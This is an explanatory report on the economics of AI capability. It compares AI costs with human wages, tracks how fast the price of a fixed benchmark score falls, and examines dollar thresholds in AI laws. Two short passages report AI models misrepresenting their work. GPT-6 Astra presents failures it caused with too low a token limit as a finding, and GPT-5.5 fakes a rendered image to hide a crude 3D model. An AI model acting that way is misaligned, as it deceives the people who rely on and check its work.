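McFadyen and colleagues offer a simple test for the last item. They compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit, and call the remaining growth weak if it is less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the final doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one or two lucky runs could change the result, so a narrow pass or fail is weak evidence. On AISI's security tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than this threshold at 50 million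 tokens.

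## Comparing AI spending with human wages

The cost ratio is what a buyer spends on AI to do a task, divided by what a person would charge for the same task. If a contractor charges $8,000 and a model does the job for $240, the ratio is 3%. When the ratio is above 100%, hiring the contractor is cheaper.

The comparison assumes that someone would take the job. A person who wants help with a crime may not find a willing contractor, so they might pay for AI even if it costs more than a contractor's wages.

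The ratio also depends on whose wage we use. If an AI costs $30 for each hour of human work it replaces, the ratio is 25% for a software engineer who earns $120 an hour and 56% for an office professional who earns $54.

### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but a longer horizon doesn't show whether the work is affordable. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate how the "hourly" cost of AI agents was changing. He defined this as the cost of a task at the model's time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for it. If the horizon and the cost of a task at the horizon both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, agents become less competitive with people.

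Ord couldn't answer the question from METR's total spending, because METR runs its agents until their performance stops improving, and sometimes for much longer. He instead used a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grew with the budget per task. He read off the point where each model did the most human work per dollar, and a later point where a 10% increase in cost lengthened the horizon by only 1%.

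At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more per hour on tasks near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so its budget per task rose from about $10 to $240. On hour-and-a-half tasks, the longest it could complete half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate.

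Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considered "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend would increasingly show what is possible at any price, and practical use would fall further behind that trend.

Ord acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from the prices of o1, an expensive older model, so their true costs might be several times lower. The chart also covered few models, and Ord did not fit a trend line or plot hourly cost against release date. Epoch AI added that every model on the chart was among the best available when it came out, so the analysis does not show how much cheaper the same performance becomes later.

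### What individual runs cost

A commenter on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking whether costs double faster than horizons do. In 2026 a critic of Ord's analysis did a similar but more detailed check using METR's records of individual runs.

For each model, the critic took the successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% time horizon and compared their cost with the cost of human labor. For frontier models at the time, the median ratio of AI cost to human cost was about 3%. The ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours, because the human work each task replaced had increased along with the AI cost per task.

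The critic then estimated the length of the longest tasks that agents could complete at least half the time without exceeding a set fraction of what a human would cost. The estimate multiplies the chance of success by the chance that a success stays under this cap. If an agent solves 70% of tasks of a certain length, and 80% of those successes are cheap enough, its success rate under the cap is 56%. The estimated task length had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, both without a cap and with one as low as 1/32 of the human's cost. The tightest caps excluded some models but barely slowed the trend.

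GPT-5 shows why the two methods disagree. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but by Ord's method, reaching a horizon in that range takes a budget of more than $10 per task. METR estimates a horizon from tasks of many lengths, so successes on four-hour tasks raise the estimate, and a low spending cap would turn those successes into failures. The budget must therefore cover the four-hour tasks, but Ord's method divides it by a horizon of less than two hours. The critic calculated that this overstates the median hourly cost of successful runs near the horizon by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

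An evaluator who wants to measure GPT-5's full horizon needs the larger budget, but a buyer with a 90-minute task will probably pay much closer to $1.29. The critic also had more and newer models, so the run-level data are better evidence about the trend.

The 3% figure is less certain. It counts only successful runs, and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failed runs raised the ratios for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but had little effect on most of the others. If half the attempts fail, the cost per success is 6% of the human price when a failure costs as much as a success, and 18% when it costs five times as much.

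Errors in the token prices probably have the opposite effect. METR's data included only the total number of tokens for each run, so the critic multiplied that total by the average of the model's input and output prices. For the 100-step Opus 5.5 run priced earlier, that average would be $12 per million tokens, 20 times the actual rate of $0.60 with caching. But the critic checked the method against a few tasks whose exact cost METR had recorded and found it reasonably accurate. The prices came from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were twice what Anthropic charged.

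METR also ran different models with different agent software, but the critic thought this would noticeably affect the trend only if it changed costs manyfold.

### Paying someone to check and redo the work

METR's cost data also leave out human checking, which can cost far more than the AI itself. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) included this cost when it tested models on office work from 44 occupations. The models produced documents such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and experts compared these with a professional's work without knowing which was which.

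On 220 of the tasks, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at median wages. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, or 474 times less, but an expert took 109 minutes to assess a draft, which cost another $86.

Patwardhan and colleagues then considered an expert who asks the model for one draft, reviews it and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

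M is the model's cost, R is the cost of the review, H is the cost of the human doing the task, and w is the probability that the draft is good enough. Here w is set to the model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which experts preferred its work to the professional's. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. If the expert reviews one draft and does the task themselves when it isn't good enough, the expected cost is M + R + (1 − w) × H, which is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the expected cost is (M + R) ÷ w, or about $222.

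These are the resulting cost ratios:

| Model | Win rate | Model alone | One draft, then redo | Repeated drafts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.02% | 111% | 189% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 0.08% | 94% | 82% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 0.2% | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 0.2% | 85% | 61% |

By the formula, using a model saves money only if w exceeds (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 24% for GPT-5. GPT-4o is the cheapest model in the table, but using it costs more than doing the work by hand, because the expert spends so much time reading bad drafts. Lower token prices would save little more, since even a free GPT-5 would save only another 76 cents per draft.

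The results depend heavily on the assumption that an expert has to redo a failed draft from scratch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) redoes the calculation with repair costs that range from nothing to a full redo. With one draft from GPT-5, the expert works between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast as without the model, and each task costs about $87 to $307, or 24% to 85% of the human cost. The lower end is almost entirely the cost of review, so a better model can't bring it down unless review also becomes faster.

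The cost also depends on the buyer's standard for an acceptable draft. Experts preferred the professional's work in at most 61% of comparisons with GPT-5, and other experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing drafts as bad or catastrophic. If the buyer redid only those, at most 18% of all drafts would need redoing, and the cost would fall to about $151, or 42% of the human price.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every bad draft. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, which is up to 1.8% of all its drafts. If the reviewer missed half of these and each one caused $20,000 of damage, the expected loss could reach about $180 per task, enough to eliminate the saving. People also make expensive mistakes, but Patwardhan and colleagues left out both those mistakes and the cost of checking a professional's work.

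The GDPval reviewer is an expert who can take over when the model fails. A novice who can't do the task alone would have to hire such an expert or risk using a bad draft. If software can check the result, R is close to zero and the cost ratio may be only a few percent. The ratio could be much higher for a misuse plan that depends on expert judgement, even with the same model and token prices.

### Freelance projects

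*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark based on real freelance projects, such as 3D models, architectural plans, animated videos and web apps. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the original professional's.

The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

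The evaluators allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 each for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If every project had used its whole budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 with Fable 5, $600 with Opus 4.8 and $800 with GPT-5.5, not counting the cost of checking. The true figures are lower, because the evaluators set the budgets so that most projects would finish without reaching them.

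The benchmark also measures "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of all the projects falls if each one goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, that can do it acceptably. Suppose people charge $600 for each of 100 projects, and an AI can do 16 of them for $150 each. The total falls from $60,000 to $52,800, so autoflation is 12%.

A buyer can get that saving only by knowing in advance which 16 projects to give to the AI. Trying the AI on all 100 projects would cost $15,000, and people would still have to do the other 84 for $50,400. That total of $65,400 is more than the buyer would spend without AI. Autoflation therefore measures how much AI could save with perfect selection, and a real buyer will save less.

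Using another AI to check the work doesn't solve this yet. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match the human results for earlier models. Its estimated automation rates for newer models were 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, two to three times the rates human evaluators found. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude. Catching this requires opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting it properly, which AI judges don't do reliably.

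The results also make it hard to apply METR's cost ratios to freelance work. On METR's tasks, models are less likely to succeed the longer a task takes a person, so it makes sense to ask what a model costs at its time horizon. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. Models could finish in minutes some digital art or coding projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

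### Testing models on a research group's own work

A smaller test by Epoch AI shows how much work can remain after a model has done most of a task. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI models' work by the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But if an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

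Models that score 65% may have saved less than 65% of the labor, because the missing parts may be the hardest. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. To correct this, a researcher would have to notice that the finding was false, trace it to the token limit and repeat the affected runs, which could take a large share of the time needed to do the experiment properly.

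Newer models haven't closed the gap. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including those two, met Epoch AI's employee standard.

One task, basic chart-making, did cross the line. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. At this point, a modest improvement in quality can cut the cost ratio sharply. Staff time makes up most of the cost as long as staff have to check and repair every chart. Most of that cost disappears once they trust the model enough to give its charts only a quick look.

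## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

The cost of getting the same benchmark score from AI can fall by 90% in a year, while a human wage changes by a few percent. A claim about what a capability costs therefore goes out of date quickly, and how quickly depends on what we hold fixed.

To measure how fast the price falls, researchers choose a benchmark score and track the cost of using the cheapest model available at each date that reaches at least that score. This cost is the fixed-capability price. Suppose the cheapest model that scores at least 70% costs $2 per question in January. In July a new model scores 74% for 50 cents, and the following January another scores 71% for 20 cents. The fixed-capability price has fallen tenfold in a year. A model that scores 95% for $5 doesn't affect this price, because cheaper models already reach 70%.

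With two dates, the conversion to a yearly rate is:

yearly fall = (first price ÷ last price)^(1 ÷ years between them)

A 100-fold fall in price over two years is a tenfold fall per year. When researchers have prices for more than two dates, they usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price over time, and the line's slope gives the yearly rate.

### The main estimates

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) applied this method to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates this trend from 2023, though coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021.

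*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimated yearly fall is 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), and 11.7-fold on AIME-style competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering is 4.7-fold, but it rests on only 13 data points, and its interval is wide enough to include a price increase.

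Other estimates vary much more. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that prices had fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Gundlach and colleagues also cite work by Erol and colleagues on cost-of-pass, the cost per correct answer, which fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 and 3.2-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Zhu estimated the price for each month with a regression on all models that had both a price and benchmark scores, rather than looking for the cheapest model.

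| Estimate | Price it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest token price at a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost per correct answer, two mathematics tests | 3.2- and 24.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at a given score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Typical token price at constant capability | 1.7-fold |

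### Why the estimates differ

The 900-fold figure comes mostly from extrapolating a short period to a full year. In Epoch AI's data, it describes the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and the trend line is fitted to only four models released within seven months. The fitted price fell about 50-fold over those months. At that rate, it would fall almost 900-fold in a year, but Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines might not last.

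Even over a longer period, the estimated rate of decline depends on how researchers fit the line. The lowest token price for a model with GPT-4's score on the same test fell from $37.50 per million in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices alone imply a fall of about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure is 40-fold a year because its fitted line starts above the first price and ends below the second.

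Token prices also don't reflect changes in how many tokens a model uses. Early reasoning models used far more tokens than their predecessors, so the cost of a correct answer fell more slowly than the price of a token. This is one reason Gundlach and colleagues give for their lower estimate. Later models sometimes used fewer tokens. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million for about the same score that December. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much, but the total bill still fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

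How fast the price falls may depend most on how long ago models first reached the capability. Roodman and Bye found that the price of achieving a given score falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, when a model first reaches it. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores, which models had reached most recently, and only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

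A single average can therefore mislead someone projecting a price. If a newly possible task costs $10,000 and its price falls 13-fold a year, it will cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two. If the quarterly fall instead slows steadily from 66% to 32% over the two years, the task will cost about $260 after one year and $28 after two.

In one of Roodman and Bye's examples of a fast early fall, the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in less than 18 months. It went from about 30 cents per question, with a model that OpenAI released on January 31, 2025, to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. (They call the earlier model o3, but OpenAI released o3-mini that day and o3 in April.)

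Zhu's estimate is lower partly because it describes the whole market. In Zhu's data, companies rarely cut the price of a model after release, and new models tend to cost about as much as the models they surpass. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. One very cheap new model has little effect on an average over hundreds of listings, but everyone willing to switch to it can pay its lower price. When Zhu weighted 56 models by how many tokens people bought through OpenRouter in 2025, the yearly fall was about 22-fold, compared with 7-fold without the weights.

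The difference was especially large in 2026. Zhu's index didn't fall between January and July, but CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports that the lowest price of reaching one level on Artificial Analysis's overall index fell from $1.22 per task in February to $0.022 in August. The company wanted a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers to see which had reused shared datasets, which cost a little over $100 in August and would have cost several thousand dollars in March.

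Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence against Roodman and Bye, because Zhu had only one measurement of token use for each model, from the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

An attacker can switch to whichever model is cheapest, so misuse is best judged with methods that track the lowest available price. By these methods, the price of a fixed capability appears to fall roughly 5- to 13-fold a year, and faster when the capability is new.

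### What a fixed score leaves out

A small model trained on questions like those in a benchmark can match an older model's score without matching its ability on other tasks. When that happens, a price trend based on the score overstates how fast the price of the capability is falling.

Epoch AI raises this concern about distilled models, which learn by imitating the output of larger ones. These models seem to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. Phi 4, the last model in the GPT-4 price comparison above, is a small model that Microsoft trained largely on text generated by other models. Its score may reflect its ability, but we should have more evidence before assuming it can replace GPT-4 in a long task.

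Zhu found signs that questions from six of the nine testable benchmarks might have leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under one standard correction for measurement error, it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 53% to 30%. Benchmarks can therefore exaggerate how much better new models are even when they rank models correctly.

Test-specific training probably doesn't explain most of the decline, though. On a lesser-known set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, which developers had less reason to train for, the cost of a given score halved about every two months between 2023 and 2025. That is about a 64-fold drop per year, faster than most estimates from famous benchmarks.

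Prices can also fall because providers accept lower profits or larger losses. If a provider first charges $1 for a task that costs it 50 cents, and a year later charges 10 cents for one that costs it 20 cents, the price has fallen tenfold but the cost only 2.5-fold. The buyer still gets the lower price, but the provider may later have to raise it. A subsidy that stays the same percentage of cost doesn't affect the yearly rate of decline. Private discounts can hide price declines, since no one outside the companies can see most of them.

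Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate technical progress from changes in profit margins. Anyone can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Hardware costs for a given level of performance fell by 30% a year (1.4-fold). Dividing the price declines by 1.4 leaves about 3-fold a year from better algorithms, training and data.

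That 3-fold figure covers only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell about 1.2-fold a year, and the interval around that estimate includes a price increase. The hardware adjustment may also be wrong for 2026, when the rental price of existing chips rose.

### Why the best performance keeps getting more expensive

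While old capabilities become cheaper, the best available performance costs more each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as developers built larger models that reasoned longer.

Both trends can hold because they concern different levels of performance:

change in the price of the best = extra cost of the better performance ÷ fall in the price of the old performance

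In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but the next improvement needs 100 times as much inference. The new best result therefore costs ten times what the old one originally did, while the old result now costs a tenth of its original price. Combining their two estimates suggests that this year's best performance costs roughly 15 to 180 times as much as last year's when both are priced on the same date.

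Some progress on benchmarks depends on spending more to run the models. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond fixed, scores improved only about half as fast as the best scores regardless of cost. Cost mattered much less on AIME and the software benchmark, where the best scores rose 14% and 12% faster than cost-adjusted ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had improved models on those tasks without directly making each answer more expensive.

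List prices show a milder version of the split. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that prices at three AI companies fell for small and mid-sized models, while flagship prices held steady or fell more slowly. In a single announcement, the ratio of OpenAI's highest model price to its lowest rose from 5:1 to 25:1.

The first demonstration of a dangerous capability may be too expensive for almost anyone to repeat, but it won't stay that expensive. Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of the first AI able to perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, which can do so only for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI considers this projection aggressive, partly because models below a certain size may be unable to do such work however well developers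 train them.

### The uncertain starting price of o3

The rate of decline also depends on the starting price, which can be hard to establish. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 private puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per puzzle.

Nobody could buy the preview, so it had no list price. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) has notes from March and December 2025 that explain how the organisation repriced the run by borrowing the price of a different OpenAI model each time. The token count never changed, so we can recalculate each version:

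| Date of price | Model whose price applies | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $4,560 |

The stated cost of the same day's work on the same computers thus rose tenfold, then fell by a factor of 7.5. Gundlach and colleagues, using an early figure, put it at about $3,000.

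In December 2025 the organisation announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle, and called this an efficiency improvement of about 390-fold in a year ($4,560 divided by $11.64). The improvement would be about 290-fold if measured from the first price in the table, and about 2,900-fold if measured from the second. Trend lines based on these three figures would project very different prices a year later.

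The comparison has other problems. OpenAI told the organisation that it had included 75% of the benchmark's public training set in the preview's training. The o3 that went on sale in April 2025 was a different model, and OpenAI said users wouldn't have access to the preview's level of computation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 53% at its medium setting and returned answers to just 37 of the 100 puzzles at its high setting. An ordinary buyer in December 2024 couldn't get an 87.5% score from o3 for $4,560 or any other sum.

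People could solve the puzzles, though, and the organisation had paid them roughly $5 per puzzle. If human labor counts as an option, this capability never cost more than about $5 per puzzle, and GPT-5.2 Pro, at $11.64, still hadn't lowered that price.

The measured fall in price also depends on which score the researcher fixes. At the December 2025 prices, the preview's 75.7% score cost $26 per puzzle, and scoring 12 points higher cost more than 170 times as much. A researcher who fixed the score at 75% would therefore start from a much lower price and measure a much smaller fall.

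### The falling cost of training

Training costs need a separate estimate because someone may want to build a specialised model, not just use an existing one. The clearest long series of training costs is for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that the original run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000.

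In January 2026, Karpathy matched GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 language tests with a run that took about three hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. The cost had fallen almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. By mid-March, the record time was down to about 1.65 hours, or about $40 at the same $3 per chip-hour. Part of the gain came from switching to a better dataset, and part from an AI agent that tried changes to the training program on its own.

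These figures cover only the final run, not the experiments behind Karpathy's published recipe. The yearly rate is an average over a long period for a small, old model, and improvements that help at this scale may work less well on much larger models.

Using models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level had been falling about threefold a year. A rougher analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 put the fall at 16- to 60-fold, depending on the method used to average the estimates for different scores. Those individual estimates ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so it is unwise to rely on any one of them.

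The faster estimates include the benefit of learning from existing models. Once someone has trained an expensive model, others can use its answers to train a cheaper one. The cost of the second model excludes the cost of the first, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the cost of reaching a new frontier falls. But it is the relevant cost for an attacker who wants to copy an existing capability.

### Repricing the $35,000 ledger

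Even a rapid fall in the price of compute reduces only the part of a project's budget spent on compute. In the earlier invented example, an AI agent built a speech recognizer for a rare dialect for $35,000, of which $15,000 went to chips and API use. If both become ten times cheaper while data and labor costs stay the same, the total falls to $21,500, only a 1.6-fold reduction.

A tenfold fall is also generous for the chips. The agent used them to train a model, and training costs may fall more slowly than the price of using one. The last column applies Karpathy's 2.5-fold rate to the chips and Roodman and Bye's 13-fold rate to the API:

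| Illustrative item | Original | After a tenfold fall | After separate falls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rented chips | $10,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| API use | $5,000 | $500 | $385 |
| Speech dataset | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Hired labor | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **$35,000** | **$21,500** | **$24,385** |

After the first tenfold fall in the cost of compute, compute makes up 7% of the total. A second tenfold fall would save another $1,350, and the other costs would still total $20,000 even if compute were free.

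The smaller total still makes the project worthwhile for people with fewer recordings. Building the recognizer paid off only above about 146 hours of recordings when it cost $35,000, but at $21,500 it pays off above about 90 hours.

AI could also reduce the other costs. The agent might do half of the engineer's 40 hours of work, saving $2,400. Once an early version of the recognizer worked reasonably well, the dialect speakers could correct its drafts instead of typing everything. If that halved their 120 hours, it would save another $2,400. Together with the tenfold fall in compute, these savings would bring the total to $16,700, lower than the original by a factor of 2.1. The 40 hours of checking are harder to cut, since someone who knows the dialect still has to notice the errors.

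The dataset's price depends on the buyer's alternatives. Making new recordings would cost $15,000, so the owner can charge $8,000. If AI tools cut that work from 250 hours to 100, new recordings would cost $6,000, and the owner would have to lower the price or lose the sale. A better model might also need fewer recordings.

But cheaper compute can make scarce inputs more expensive. If more people can afford to build a recognizer, they will compete for the same few speakers and the same dataset. Raising the speakers' pay from $40 to $80 an hour would add $4,800 to the original bill, more than a third of what the project saved on compute.

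The total would fall much further if a general model learned the dialect, because nobody would then need to pay for the chips, dataset and speakers to build a recognizer. At $1 per hour of speech, transcribing 100 hours with the model would cost $100. A forecast that lowered each item in the old budget by a steady percentage would miss this drop, because it would still assume that someone had to build a recognizer.

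## What falling prices do to thresholds fixed in dollars

Lawmakers and security analysts often set thresholds in dollars, such as $100 million for training a model or $10,000 for a small criminal's budget. These thresholds stay fixed while the price of any given AI capability falls below them.

### How long a price takes to cross a line

Suppose a capability costs P dollars today and its price falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs P ÷ r^t. It reaches a threshold of T dollars when P ÷ r^t = T, or r^t = P/T. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the crossing time:

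t = ln(P/T) ÷ ln(r)

If prices fall 13-fold a year, a capability that costs $1 million today reaches $1,000 in about 2.7 years. If they fall 5-fold a year, it takes 4.3 years. A tenfold error in today's price changes these times by only 0.9 years at the faster rate and 1.4 years at the slower one.

The formula assumes a constant r, which is probably false. In Roodman and Bye's data, the yearly price fall slows from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over a capability's first two years. If it slows steadily and then holds, a new capability becomes ten times cheaper in about 7 months, compared with 11 months at a constant 13-fold yearly fall. A 1,000-fold fall takes 2.7 years either way, and a 10,000-fold fall takes 4.2 years instead of 3.6. Using the average rate therefore overestimates how long the price takes to reach a nearby threshold and underestimates it for a distant one.

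Actual prices also fall in steps, because the lowest price changes only when someone releases a cheaper model or finds a better method. Some prices rise, as H100 rental prices did during 2026. That increase pushed the cost of a project needing a fixed number of chip-hours further above any threshold it already exceeded.

A project's total cost may never fall below a threshold fixed in dollars if some of its costs stay constant. Suppose a project needs L dollars of data and labor at constant prices and A dollars of compute, which gets r times cheaper every year. Its total cost falls to a threshold of T dollars after ln(A ÷ (T − L)) ÷ ln(r) years, but it never gets there if T is at or below L. The speech recognizer priced earlier needed $20,000 of data and labor and $15,000 of compute. If the compute gets ten times cheaper every year, the project costs less than $25,000 after about six months,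 but it will never cost less than $20,000.

If the price of a capability falls by a factor of r each year, it must cost at least T × r^t today to stay above a threshold of T dollars for t years. At a 13-fold yearly fall, a capability has to cost $1.69 million now to stay above $10,000 for two years. To support that two-year claim through failed attempts, an evaluator would need to spend about $5 million without a success, compared with $30,000 to support the claim that the capability costs more than $10,000 today.

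### Thresholds on developers' spending

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The thresholds for a fine-tuned version of a covered model were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

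New York's legislature passed a bill with the same two conditions the following June. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. It also covered models distilled from them if the compute cost more than $5 million. The duties fell on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original bill as covering developers that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model, but the $5 million threshold applied only to distilled models.

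Both bills priced compute at the start of training, so a later fall in chip prices wouldn't change a model's status. But which price to use was open to argument. On the earlier H100 assumptions, 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic cost $95 million at October 2026's average transaction price and $122 million at the median advertised price. SB 1047 called for average market prices "as reasonably assessed by the developer", which might have allowed the lower figure. The RAISE Act specified average *published* prices, which suggests the higher one. The same training run could therefore have been exempt in California and covered in New York.

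SB 1047's dollar amounts would have risen each year with California's consumer prices, starting in 2026. A state agency would have updated the operation counts from 2027 but, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech noted, could not have changed the dollar threshold.

Adjusting for consumer prices moves this threshold in the wrong direction. Suppose hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper each year and better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of performance threefold, in line with the slower estimates given earlier. The cost of training an equally good model then falls 4.2-fold a year. With 3% inflation, the gap grows like this:

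| Years after the law passes | Threshold adjusted for inflation | Cost of training an equally good model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $103 million | $24 million |
| 2 | $106 million | $5.7 million |
| 3 | $109 million | $1.3 million |

Nearly all of the gap comes from cheaper training, and the inflation adjustment adds a little more. SB 1047 made the same adjustment to its definition of critical harm, which included cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage. The adjustment makes sense there because repair costs do tend to rise with other prices.

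Neither New York's nor California's current law uses the cost of compute. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with its compute-cost thresholds still in place, after legislators agreed to replace them. The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations alone and puts the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California had already adopted both figures in its 2025 successor to SB 1047, SB 53, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page summarises.

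A fixed revenue threshold, by contrast, covers more companies each year, because more AI companies pass $500 million as they grow. But revenue measures the size of a business, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a dangerous model while staying below the threshold. In California, a developer that meets only the operations threshold still has to publish a transparency report, though a less detailed one, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

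The operations threshold may also miss capable models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On a plain reading of both laws, they aren't frontier models and don't need the transparency reports required of those that are. Anthropic may still have duties as a company if it has trained any model above the threshold. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection that around 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

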